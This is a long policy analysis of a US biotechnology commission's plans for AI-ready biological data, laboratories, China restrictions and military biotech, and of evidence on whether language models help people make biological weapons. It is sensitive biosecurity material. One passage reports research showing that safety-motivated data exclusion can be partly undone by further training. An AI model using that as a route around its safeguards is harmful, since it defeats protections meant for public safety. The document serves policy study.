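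The commission gives cloud labs the least money of any item in the table. The National Science Foundation would first survey existing facilities, then pay for at least two new laboratories and later at least three more. If all $80 million went to new buildings, each of the five would get $16 million, but the program also has to maintain the existing network. The commissioners describe the cost of building and staffing a highly automated laboratory as significant. They would spend more than four times as much on genomes from public lands, although models need measurements of function more. The commission returned to the subject in a November 2025 discussion paper, which argued for more automated and distributed scientific discovery, according to *Biotech policy is getting attention on the Hill* (2025), a post by a University of Virginia researcher.

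### The research centers and grand challenges

Each of the six Centers for Biotechnology would have its own specialty and get about $200 million over five years. The Department of Energy would choose them through a competition among its 17 national laboratories. The commissioners say the country lacks places where researchers can combine biology with heavy computing, take advanced measurements and work on large-scale production. They also list "risk-assessment testbeds" as missing, but do not say what these would test.

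The $5 billion challenge to make biology predictable is by far the largest spending item in the report, at a third of the total. Researchers would work out how genes produce an organism's physical traits, develop more precise editing tools, build a computer model of a whole cell, and find early signs of whether a process will work in a factory. The commissioners propose basic funding for every selected team, more for teams that reach milestones, and a large award for a team that solves the challenge.

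Paying for results makes sense when success is clearly defined. Protein folding had a clear test because researchers could compare a predicted shape with a measured one. The commissioners set no such test for "predictably engineerable" biology and leave program managers to define the milestones. They also deliberately do not say which agency should fund which part. They are more specific about the smaller manufacturing challenge, for which they suggest yearly budgets and a lead agency for each of four research areas.

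### What has become law and what is pending

Congress has passed a narrow version of the data plan. Section 245 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 245*, gave the Secretary of Defense until December 2026 to set requirements for storing biological data so that AI models can use the data. The requirements must cover data quality, privacy and different levels of security for different data.

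Section 245 applies only to data from research "entirely funded" by the Department of Defense. If a university project also has money from the NIH, its data fall outside the rule. The Secretary decides which datasets qualify, based on their type, size, funding or sensitivity, and must consult researchers so that the rules are not too burdensome. *Biotech policy is getting attention on the Hill* describes the provision as a "subtle but important 'data plumbing' move". That seems right, because the provision could improve the Pentagon's own collections but does not create a national resource.

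The national resource depends on the U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), which Young, Padilla and two other senators introduced on 11 June 2026, with a companion bill in the House. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would choose a national laboratory within 180 days. The laboratory would test a first version with a few kinds of data within two years and complete the Web within five. The bill authorizes $500 million over the five years, $200 million less than the commission wanted. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. In August, the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), still listed no action after its introduction.

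S. 4069, the bill on standards, has also made little progress. Young and Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced it in March 2026, and in mid-November the Congressional Research Service still listed it only as introduced. It would give NIST two years to write the definitions and standards, and it would expire after ten years. The U.S. Senate text specifies no funding amount. The bill would also create a public database at NIST as a "single point of access" for AI-ready biological data, while the other bill would create a "single point of entry" at the Department of Energy. If Congress passed both without changes, researchers could have two access points that were each meant to be the only one.

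The plan for public lands also has a bill, the America's Living Library Act. All four legislators on the commission sponsor it, according to NSCEB (2026), and its supporters include Ginkgo Bioworks, the company of the commission's former chair, and PacBio, which makes sequencing machines. House appropriators have encouraged the NIH to study whether a platform could link AI-ready medical datasets with models trained on them. Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

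### Data that help with both medicine and harm

Better data improve a model's predictions for harmful uses as well as beneficial ones. Measurements of how viruses enter human cells help scientists design vaccines and gene therapies, but a model trained on the same measurements might help someone design a more dangerous virus. The commission's plan would produce more data of many kinds, make them easier to combine and put them in the format that models learn from best. It could therefore make models more capable of helping with both kinds of work.

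The Congressional Research Service points out that AI-generated designs may not work when someone makes and tests them, which limits the danger in practice. But the plan is meant to make designs work more often and to speed up testing, so this protection will weaken if the plan succeeds. Cloud labs also run experiments for remote customers, and the commissioners propose no check on who those customers are or what they order in their recommendation on these labs.

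In early 2026, a group of researchers proposed in *Science* to limit access to some of the data themselves through "Biosecurity Data Levels", a five-step scale similar to the safety levels of biological laboratories. Most biological data would stay open to everyone. Controls would become stricter for the small share that connects a pathogen's genes to dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads. Approved researchers could still work with those data under supervision.

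Some developers have left such data out of training. Evo 2, a large model of DNA released by the Arc Institute in California in 2025, was trained without data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Its developers found that it performed poorly on those viruses, as they had intended.

The evidence is mixed on whether excluding data from training has a lasting effect. Evo 2 is free to download, so others can train it further. *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model regained part of the missing ability after further training on some of the kind of data its makers had left out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with language models. Removing text about biological threats before training did not harm the models' other abilities, and they stayed poor at the subject even after further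 training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a question.

These studies do not conflict, because they cover different kinds of model. Both suggest that excluding data delays a determined person, and that the delay depends partly on how hard the missing data are to get. Evo 2's developers excluded genomes that anyone can download from public databases. Exclusion and access limits could work considerably better for data that a government has not yet collected or published, since outsiders would not have the missing data to add back.

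Supporters of open science have good reasons to resist such limits. Laboratories share virus sequences quickly during an outbreak so others can develop tests and vaccines. A model trained without data on human viruses is also of little use in fighting them. Approval procedures tend to favor large institutions in rich countries over small laboratories elsewhere, and other scientists cannot easily check results that depend on restricted data. The main public sequence databases in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange their contents, so an American restriction on existing data would achieve very little.

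Most of these objections are strongest against withdrawing data that are already public. They are weaker against limiting access to a small amount of new data about what makes pathogens dangerous, provided qualified scientists can get access quickly. It may be hard to decide which data to limit, though, because scientists often learn that a result is dangerous only after producing it.

### What the commission and the bills provide

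The commissioners gave a good deal of thought to security in the Web, mostly to protect medical privacy and trade secrets and to keep American data from China. NSCEB defines "sensitive biological data" as data that could identify a person or a group. This definition covers a patient's genome but not detailed measurements of a deadly virus, even though the commission's general definition of biological data includes viruses. Its examples of sensitive data from non-human organisms are farm yields and manufacturing conditions, which companies may want to keep secret.

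The commissioners distinguish data about what a biological system is, such as a DNA sequence, from data about what it does, and recommend "special consideration" for the second kind. The Biosecurity Data Levels are based on much the same distinction. But the commissioners do not apply the distinction to pathogens or explain what the special consideration would involve. They leave most access decisions to be made case by case, and separately suggest that NIST develop biosecurity standards as part of its wider work on biotechnology.

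The Web of Biological Data Act, a U.S. Senate bill, goes somewhat further. It requires safeguards that match the sensitivity of the data "to prevent misuse", and the managing laboratory must work with federal biosecurity agencies. This wording would allow tiered access to pathogen data but doesn't require it, because the bill never defines sensitivity. The laboratory's director would have to settle the matter with a twelve-member advisory board on which industry has four seats and at least one member must be an expert in biosecurity research. The board's stated purpose is to oversee the project and make the data as usable as possible. The laboratory would have to report security weaknesses to Congress every year, but not cases in which an approved user misused the data.

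S. 4069 does not mention misuse or biosecurity, but officials worried about a dataset could hold it back in two ways. The director of NIST may decide that a dataset is not AI-ready even if it meets the definition, and agencies may choose which datasets they publish. Section 245 gives the Pentagon a clearer option, since its rules must allow exceptions for data that "may implicate national security".

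Other federal rules do little to fill the gap. The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research covers some laboratory work based on computer-generated designs. According to the Congressional Research Service, it prohibits purely computational research, including the development of models that could design new biological agents, only if a country or other entity of concern is involved. Unless Congress changes the bills, the people who build the Web will therefore have to decide which pathogen data a model may learn from, probably while under pressure to connect as many databases as they can.

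## Military use of biotechnology and restrictions on China

Chapter 3 of the commission's report, on defense, calls for US forces to use more biotechnology and for the United States to stop American money, technology and data from helping China's forces do the same. AI has a smaller role in this chapter than in the plans for data and laboratories, but several restrictions that Congress and the Treasury have since written cover AI models.

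### Biotechnology for US forces

Most of the products the commissioners want the military to use are ordinary materials made in a new way. Under recommendation 3.2a, companies would build commercial plants that use living cells to make rocket propellant, jet fuel, ship coatings and textiles for uniforms. The Pentagon started a program for this in 2024 and gave 34 companies planning grants worth over $60 million in total. In the next phase, it intends to award up to $100 million per company. NSCEB asks Congress for at least $762 million over five years, enough for seven of the largest awards. The program draws on a general fund for defense production, and the commissioners fear that the Pentagon will spend the money on something else.

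A company that has finished building a biomanufacturing plant may still have trouble selling to the military. Many military product specifications assume traditional manufacturing, so a chemical made by microbes can fail to qualify even if it works well. The commissioners want the Pentagon to change those specifications and to promise purchases in advance. AI does little to help products qualify or to secure buyers, since an AI-designed enzyme has to meet the same specifications as any other.

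In a study for the commission, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine gave AI a larger role. They proposed a research network, led by the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, that would produce AI-ready data, test new technology and assess its risks.

Recommendation 3.1a would have the Pentagon write ethical principles for military biotechnology, much as an advisory board wrote five principles for military AI after 2018. The commissioners suggest that the principles cover environmental effects and treatments that improve soldiers' performance. For such treatments, the Pentagon would have to consider informed consent, whether the effects are reversible and whether soldiers' children could inherit them. Consent is a difficult issue because soldiers are expected to follow orders, and the commissioners leave it to the Pentagon. They do not address whether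 a military laboratory may use an AI model to design a dangerous virus to test a vaccine against it.

The commission's broadest claim about defense is that "the best deterrent is to master biotechnology". Strategists call this deterrence by denial, in which an enemy gives up on an attack because it would probably fail rather than because it fears retaliation. The commission wants the Pentagon to have a "pathogen-agnostic" detection system, which could identify a germ that nobody has seen before. One way is to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, whereas an ordinary test checks for one known germ. Such a system would be especially useful against an agent designed with AI.

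Better detection and faster vaccines would make a biological attack less rewarding. But defenders have to prepare for many agents because an attacker needs only one that works, and early warning saves few lives if the vaccine arrives a year later. "Mastering biotechnology" also includes work that would not deter an attack. A plant that makes jet fuel may be worth building, but it cannot readily switch to vaccines, which need sterile conditions and regulatory approval.

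### American investment in Chinese biotechnology

Under recommendation 3.3a, American investors would have to notify the government when they put money into certain kinds of Chinese biotechnology. The commissioners argued that the government knows too little about these investments, partly because about 20 percent of deals involving US investment in China have no reported value. After a year, the Treasury would report what it had learned, and Congress could then decide whether to prohibit any of these investments.

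On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed adding biotechnology to its outbound investment rules and going straight to prohibition. The current rules, in force since January 2025, cover semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. According to Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026), they already reach some biology because they ban certain investments in AI systems trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^24 computing operations. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, put the program into law and let the Treasury add technologies.

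The proposal covers far more than advanced research. According to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China's MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026), it would bar Americans from buying a stake in, or forming a joint venture with, a Chinese company that uses a "biological system" to develop or make pharmaceutical compounds. The Treasury does not define a biological system, and its list of compounds includes conventional small-molecule drugs. The proposal also covers robots and software for automated experiments and some bioinformatics tools, so the ban could apply to a Chinese company that designs drugs with AI on two grounds. Ordinary licensing would stay legal, so an American drugmaker could buy the rights to a drug that a Chinese company had designed with AI, but could not buy shares in the company.

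Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the decision "a victory for the American people" in the committee's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026). Crowley, the head of the industry group BIO, was more guarded, saying "We cannot restrict our way to success," according to BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals*. The Treasury acknowledges in the proposal that restrictions could harm public health or American companies, and it has asked whether to limit the rule to frontier technologies. Comments were due on 7 December 2026, and the law requires final rules by 13 March 2027.

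In August 2026, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Biotech Investment National Security Act, which would extend government screening to licensing deals (Bergeson, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*).

Requiring a year of notifications before a ban, as the commission planned, would have been better. The Treasury would have learned which investments give Chinese companies skills or contacts they could not get elsewhere, and could have used that evidence to write a narrower ban.

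### The BIOSECURE Act

In Recommendation 2.5b, the commissioners proposed barring companies that work with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies or the Department of Health and Human Services from using Chinese biotechnology suppliers that threaten national security. They feared that such suppliers would pass data to the Chinese government, or cut off American customers on its orders. Congress enacted a broader version, the BIOSECURE Act, as section 851 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA. The act applies to executive agencies generally, according to Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions* (2025).

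Under the act, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, must publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern". The act itself names no companies, as Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026) points out. A 2024 bill that failed to pass had named five: WuXi AppTec, WuXi Biologics, BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics. A company can be put on OMB's list if the Pentagon already lists it as a "Chinese military company" under section 1260H of an earlier defense act and OMB finds that it is involved in biotechnology equipment or services. OMB can also add other companies after consulting several agencies. Those companies may contest the decision before OMB makes it public, according to Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025).

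Once the ban takes effect, a federal agency may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from a listed company. It also may not sign a contract with anyone who will knowingly use that company's equipment or services to carry out the contract, or pay for such use through a grant or loan. For example, a university could not spend a federal grant on gene sequencing by a listed company. But a drugmaker could still hire the same company for work not funded by a federal contract or grant, and the act does not restrict Medicare and Medicaid payments, as Hogan Lovells' *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"* notes. The act also makes exceptions for public health emergencies and for genetic and similar data that is publicly or commercially available, according to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2026). An agency can get a waiver for up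 to a year, with one extension of 180 days, if OMB approves and Congress is notified.

The ban takes effect in stages, which Fox Rothschild's *New BIOSECURE Act Targets Foreign-Linked Biotech* sets out:

1. OMB publishes the list within a year of the act, by 18 December 2026.
2. OMB issues guidance within another 180 days.
3. The government revises its procurement rules within a year of the guidance.
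4. The ban begins 60 to 90 days after that revision.
5. Existing contracts with listed companies may continue for five years, except with companies already on the Pentagon's list.

If every office takes all the time it is allowed, the ban will begin in mid to late 2028 and the last old contracts will run until about 2033, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). The commission's three-year deadline falls in April 2028, before the ban would apply to anyone. OMB had not published its list by 26 November 2026, when Legal 500 still gave 18 December as the expected date.

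On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec, the commission's main example of dependence on China, on its own list, saying that a Chinese state body indirectly owned the company and that it had indirect ties to China's army. WuXi AppTec denied this and sued three days later. In August a federal court found that the company was likely to win and issued a preliminary injunction, and in November the Pentagon announced the company's removal from the list. The case continues, and the Pentagon may list the company again on new grounds. OMB could separately designate it.

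The long delay is a concession to drugmakers, which can need up to eight years to change manufacturers. Spare capacity elsewhere is also shrinking. In a 2026 survey by BioPlan Associates, a research firm, 49 percent of respondents had trouble finding a contractor with capacity to grow mammalian cells, which many modern medicines require, up from 39 percent in 2024.

### Data and controls shared with allies

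A 2024 executive order and a 2024 act already limit transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China. In Recommendation 4.2a, the commissioners ask Congress to check that both work and to add powers if they don't. They warn that what counts as sensitive changes as the science advances. Data about gut microbes, for example, seemed harmless until researchers found they could identify people from their microbes. Limits on transfers can keep a private set of patient genomes out of a Chinese model's training data, but they can do little about collections that anyone can download or models already trained on them.

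Export controls have a similar weakness. The commissioners acknowledge that much of biotechnology's value lies in people, data, intellectual property and industrial processes, which controls on goods do not easily contain. Recommendation 3.3b therefore asks the Commerce Department only to consider country-wide controls on a few highly sophisticated items. The two recommendations in section 6.2 would bring in allies, since China can otherwise buy the same machine from another country. The State Department would write a strategy within a year for aligning export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an existing export control group, includes Russia and decides by consensus, so its lists change slowly. The department would also send more people to technical standards bodies. China sits on 200 more committees of the International Organization for Standardization than the United States does.

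AI comes under these measures unevenly:

| Measure | AI models | Products designed with AI | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military manufacturing (3.2a) | Not covered | Treated like other products | Not covered |
| Current investment rules | Large models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not covered | Not covered |
| Proposed investment rules | Also some bioinformatics tools and software for automated experiments | Drugs and some materials made or developed with a biological system | Not named |
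| BIOSECURE Act | Software related to gene sequencers, and any category OMB adds | Affected if federally funded work uses a listed company | Biological data services |
| Bulk data limits (4.2a) | Not covered | Not covered | Data that could identify a person or group |
| Shared export controls (6.2b) | Not named | Not named | Not named, as the focus is on equipment |

Only the investment rules deal directly with AI models. They restrict who may fund a model but not who may use it, so a Chinese laboratory can still download an American biological design tool that its developer has released publicly.

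### The Pentagon's new office and the pending bills

The fiscal 2026 NDAA created a Biotechnology Management Office in the Pentagon and set the rules on storing data for AI. In its July 2025 version of the bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee described the office as the place to develop, buy and maintain biotechnology for the whole department. NSCEB's *SASC Recognizes Importance of Biotechnology in Shaping Conventional Warfare* (2025) lists other provisions in that version, including a biotechnology strategy and guidelines on ethical use that correspond to recommendation 3.1a. The committee also proposed $15 million for AI-ready biological data and $5 million for an "AIxBio Sandbox", compared with $157 million for a single synthetic biology laboratory at the Naval Research Laboratory.

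For fiscal 2027, the same committee approved two provisions on the spread of dangerous or valuable knowledge, according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). Section 882 would have the Pentagon prohibit certain organizations it works with from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern. Section 1654 would require a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and bar the Pentagon from buying models inconsistent with it. The purchase ban could influence products well beyond the military, because a developer that wants Pentagon contracts may find it easier to make one safe version than two. The ban would not constrain developers that don't sell to the Pentagon, or models that people can download for free.

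House members submitted many of the commission's other proposals as amendments, which NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists. The proposals include export-control diplomacy and a requirement that public companies disclose any critical supplier in a country such as China that they could not replace. Submitted amendments do not automatically become part of the bill, and in mid-November 2026 negotiators were still working on a joint text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Democrats had won control of both chambers for the next Congress, and the parties disagreed over total defense spending and military action against Iran.

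Khanna also submitted the two critical-infrastructure bills of September 2026, which both follow recommendation 2.4a, as amendments. One would designate biotechnology and biomanufacturing facilities as critical infrastructure (a status given to systems such as the power grid) under the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The other would have CISA treat genetic data systems the same way and work with their owners to protect them. The commissioners wanted to fit biotechnology into the 16 existing critical sectors rather than create a new one. They also asked for coordination on biosecurity where genetic data connect to machines that make DNA, because a hacker could do more there than steal information. For AI, the genetic data bill would mainly protect training data from theft or tampering.

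Representative Sheri Biggs, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the Biotech Defense Act (H.R. 10859) on 22 October 2026. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology In U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology* (2026), the bill would require the Pentagon to study how foreign adversaries use biotechnology for military purposes, develop biological agents and could disrupt military supply chains. The Pentagon would then plan a response with allies and include that plan in the National Defense Strategy.

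### Whether defense can look like offense

The main objection to the commission's defense plans is that they could create what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself frighten another, whose reaction leaves both less safe. For example, a laboratory needs an engineered strain of anthrax to test whether a vaccine stops it. A foreign intelligence service that learns about the strain but not the vaccine may conclude that the laboratory is making weapons, and its government may start a weapons program in response.

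The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention leaves plenty of room for such misreadings. It forbids biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so the legality of an experiment depends partly on its purpose. The convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have created some. That September *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small production plant to study the threat. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal.

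Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel, three specialists in biological arms control, raised the same concern soon afterwards in *Biodefense Crossing the Line*. Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty. The three objected to plans for a federal biodefense center that would modify and disperse dangerous germs to assess threats, and argued that other countries would see this as weapons development. AI makes the problem harder because a model that predicts how a virus could escape a vaccine is useful for both defense and attack, and an inspector who found it on a server could not tell which purpose it was meant for.

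The commission calls for "superior and overwhelming capabilities" in military biotechnology while keeping the American ban on biological weapons. Its glossary lists a Chinese term for "biological dominance" as evidence that China's military regards biology as a domain of warfare. A Chinese officer could read the American phrase as evidence that the US military holds the same view.

The commissioners do not discuss the security dilemma in their defense chapter, but some of their points could answer it. The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969 and destroyed its stockpile, and they write that it will never have an offensive program again. They cite State Department findings that Russia and North Korea have such programs in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and that some Chinese research may violate it. On this view, weak defenses would leave Americans exposed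 to countries that already ignore the rules. The commissioners also expect published ethical principles to let the United States "lead by example".

Soviet history partly supports each side. Moscow signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons program, so American restraint did not produce Soviet restraint. But Ken Alibek, a senior official of that program who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. The United States had in fact given up its program years earlier, but he was not convinced until he spent a few days visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991.

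Specialists also disagree about deterrence by denial. Christine Parthemore and Andy Weber, both former Pentagon officials, supported it in a 2021 article for *War on the Rocks*, arguing that rapid detection and medical countermeasures could make biological weapons too ineffective to be worth having. Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological weapons, was less hopeful, arguing in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003) that these weapons favor the attacker and that offensive, defensive and civilian work overlap so much that outsiders struggle to tell them apart.

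Much of what Parthemore and Weber recommend would not alarm anyone. A network that monitors air or wastewater for unknown germs cannot be used as a weapon, and the government can describe it openly. The objection applies mainly to secret work with dangerous agents. Letting others inspect that work would reassure them more than a promise of good intentions, but the defense chapter contains no proposal for foreign visits or fuller public accounts of biodefense research. The commissioners could reply that openness would reveal weaknesses in American defenses to enemies. That is a good reason to keep particular results secret, but a less convincing reason to hide the existence and purpose of a whole project.

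The restrictions on China may also conflict with Article X of the treaty, which promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. China and many developing countries have long complained that Western export controls break this promise. Defenders of the controls point to Article III, which forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons. That is a strong defense of controls on equipment that a weapons program would need, but a much weaker one of the Treasury's proposal, which cites the spread of biological weapons as one of its reasons but also covers investment in ordinary medicines.

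## The 2024 assessment of AI-enabled biological risk and how it has held up

In January 2024, fifteen months before the final report, the commission's staff assessed how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. They did so as part of a set of four short papers on AIxBio. The first three cover the technology, its uses and its risks, and the fourth covers policy options. Each of the first three ends with a notice that staff wrote it with input from the commissioners and that its content does not necessarily represent the commission's official positions. The judgments in those three papers are therefore the staff's, although later writers have cited them as the commission's.

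### A table of tools and users

NSCEB staff distinguish large language models from biological design tools in *White Paper 1* (2024). They write that anyone can type a question into a chatbot, but that a design tool is no use to someone without training in biology and computer science. Sandbrink had already drawn this distinction in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (June 2023). He thought language models might remove some of the barriers that had held back earlier weapons programs.

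The staff then name three risks of AIxBio. The first is that the United States fails to use AI in biotechnology and cedes ground to its competitors. The second is that inaccurate models waste researchers' time and money, and the third is that AI helps someone create or spread a harmful agent. The staff do not call this a ranking, but the final report emphasizes these subjects in much the same order. NSCEB's *White Paper 2* (2024) covers only useful applications, such as proteins that keep bread fresh for longer and algorithms that speed up antibody development.

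The risk assessment itself is in NSCEB's *White Paper 3* (2024), which is two pages long. The staff advise policymakers to consider the type of tool, the skill of the user and the user's intent. They sort the risks by tool and skill in a table adapted from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology:

| User | Risks from language models | Risks from biological design tools |
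|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Novices may believe they know everything needed to make a weapon | None of concern, as the tools are probably out of reach |
| Expert | None of concern | More harmful pathogens, designs that evade screening or detection, and a small chance of unintended harm |

Each cell of the original table also lists advantages, and some of them are strange. For experts using language models, the staff list help with ideas for developing or dispersing new pathogens and toxins as an advantage, presumably meaning an advantage to the user. But they also write in that cell that there are no risks of concern, and the paper does not reconcile the two entries.

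### The evidence the staff had

The staff's main conclusion is that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon. They argue that the models offer no information beyond what is already on the internet, and that changing a virus takes extensive hands-on training that a model cannot provide.

They support the first reason with an article in *Foreign Policy* and a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The RAND study compared plans for biological attacks that people wrote with and without a language model. Experts saw no statistically significant difference in quality, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The study is relevant evidence, but it covered only written plans and did not test whether people could carry them out in a laboratory.

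White Paper 3 says that few empirical studies measure the actual risk, and White Paper 1 says that there is "very little quantitative study" of it. The staff qualify their conclusion with "at this time" and advise developers to think about safeguards before the models improve. In January 2024, they could support the claim that nobody had shown a significant increase in risk, but not the stronger claim that there was no such increase.

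Later citations sometimes dropped the qualifications. *Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, an essay proposing research on the subject, cites both the RAND study and the commission's paper as reports that "claimed no effect". The commission's staff ran no experiment of their own and relied partly on RAND, so the essay in effect counts one piece of evidence twice.

### Amateurs with language models

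Uplift is specialists' term for how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The direct way to measure it is to give one group a model, withhold it from another, and compare what the two groups can do.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received no laboratory training beyond safety and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

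Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

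On this measure, the staff's 2024 conclusion held up, even with models from a year and a half later. The results gave less support to their reasons. Participants with the models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. They grew cells about six days sooner, and 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Models evidently help in ways that a search engine doesn't, though most people who use them still fail in the end.

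Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on recognizing healthy cells by eye. Biologists usually learn these skills from a mentor, but 55% of these beginners learned them from the internet. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hands-on skill is therefore a less uniform barrier than the staff assumed, since it stopped relatively few people at the first core task but nearly everyone before the end of the third.

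The trial also bears on the one risk the staff named for amateurs, that a chatbot would give them false confidence. Over the eight weeks, people who had the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. This gives little sign that the models made beginners overconfident, though it doesn't directly measure self-confidence. Wrong answers mostly wasted their time, as White Paper 1 had predicted. In the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong materials.

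Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial lost much of its power because so few people finished the core tasks. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers later combined all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they devised after the fact, and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models don't have an enormous effect on beginners, but they could still have a moderate one.

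Other limits make it difficult to apply the result to a real attacker. The participants' work was made easier by a fully equipped laboratory and materials they did not have to obtain. They also did the steps as separate exercises and never had to join them into one project. On the other hand, they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture to them. The companies' safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, were switched off, so the trial shows what the models could do, not what the public versions would allow. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

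The trial's models are now more than a year old, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case. Benchmark scores have risen since, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that AI systems match or exceed experts on several tests of knowledge relevant to biosecurity, according to *BioFirewall* (2026). But the trial gives reason to be careful with such scores, because its models had also done well on biology benchmarks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tries to narrow the gap between benchmarks and real use by having novices work with several models over longer periods, but its tasks are all on a computer.

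### What the developers' ratings mean

AI companies have published more worrying assessments of how much AI could help novices. In July 2025, while the Boston participants were still at work, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and use software, as "High" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's rules define a High model as one that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company called the rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this.

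Two months earlier, Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift, according to its *System card* for the model. By September 2026 its position was firmer. In its Transparency Hub summaries, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make existing chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found that the model does not reach the higher CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons.

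Companies use ratings of this kind to decide which safeguards to apply. Rating a harmless model as dangerous means some biology students get unhelpful answers, but rating a dangerous model as harmless could contribute to a catastrophe. A company can therefore reasonably act well before it has proof, so its rating is not proof that the model is dangerous. Anthropic, for example, gave the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 a CB-1 rating after automated tests alone, without the human trials it runs on its leading models.

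The wording can also change in ways that outsiders cannot easily interpret. In June 2026 Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who lack the ability to make such weapons. Three months later it treated the next version, Sonnet 5.5, as able to significantly help people with a basic background. The model may have improved, or the company may have become more cautious. Sonnet 5.5 scored the same as its predecessor or higher on the three relevant automated tests, but those scores don't show which explanation is correct.

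The ratings and the laboratory trial can both be right. Hong and colleagues measured the average gain among ordinary beginners, whereas a company has to worry about its most capable and persistent users. Companies support their ratings with tests, including trials in which people plan how to acquire a weapon. But they choose the tests and thresholds themselves, and they have commercial reasons to rate a model either high or low, since a high rating advertises a powerful model and a low one avoids restrictions on customers. For amateurs, the measured uplift is modest and uncertain, and developers are taking precautions against a possibility that no published laboratory experiment has confirmed.

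### Experts with language models

The staff's entry of "none of concern" for experts who use language models now looks like the weakest in the table. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners gained so little partly because they could not tell a good answer from a bad one or think of the right follow-up question. A trained biologist can do both. If this explanation is right, language models help experts more than amateurs, and the staff were concerned about the wrong group.

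*Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company again released the next version as one model in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity.

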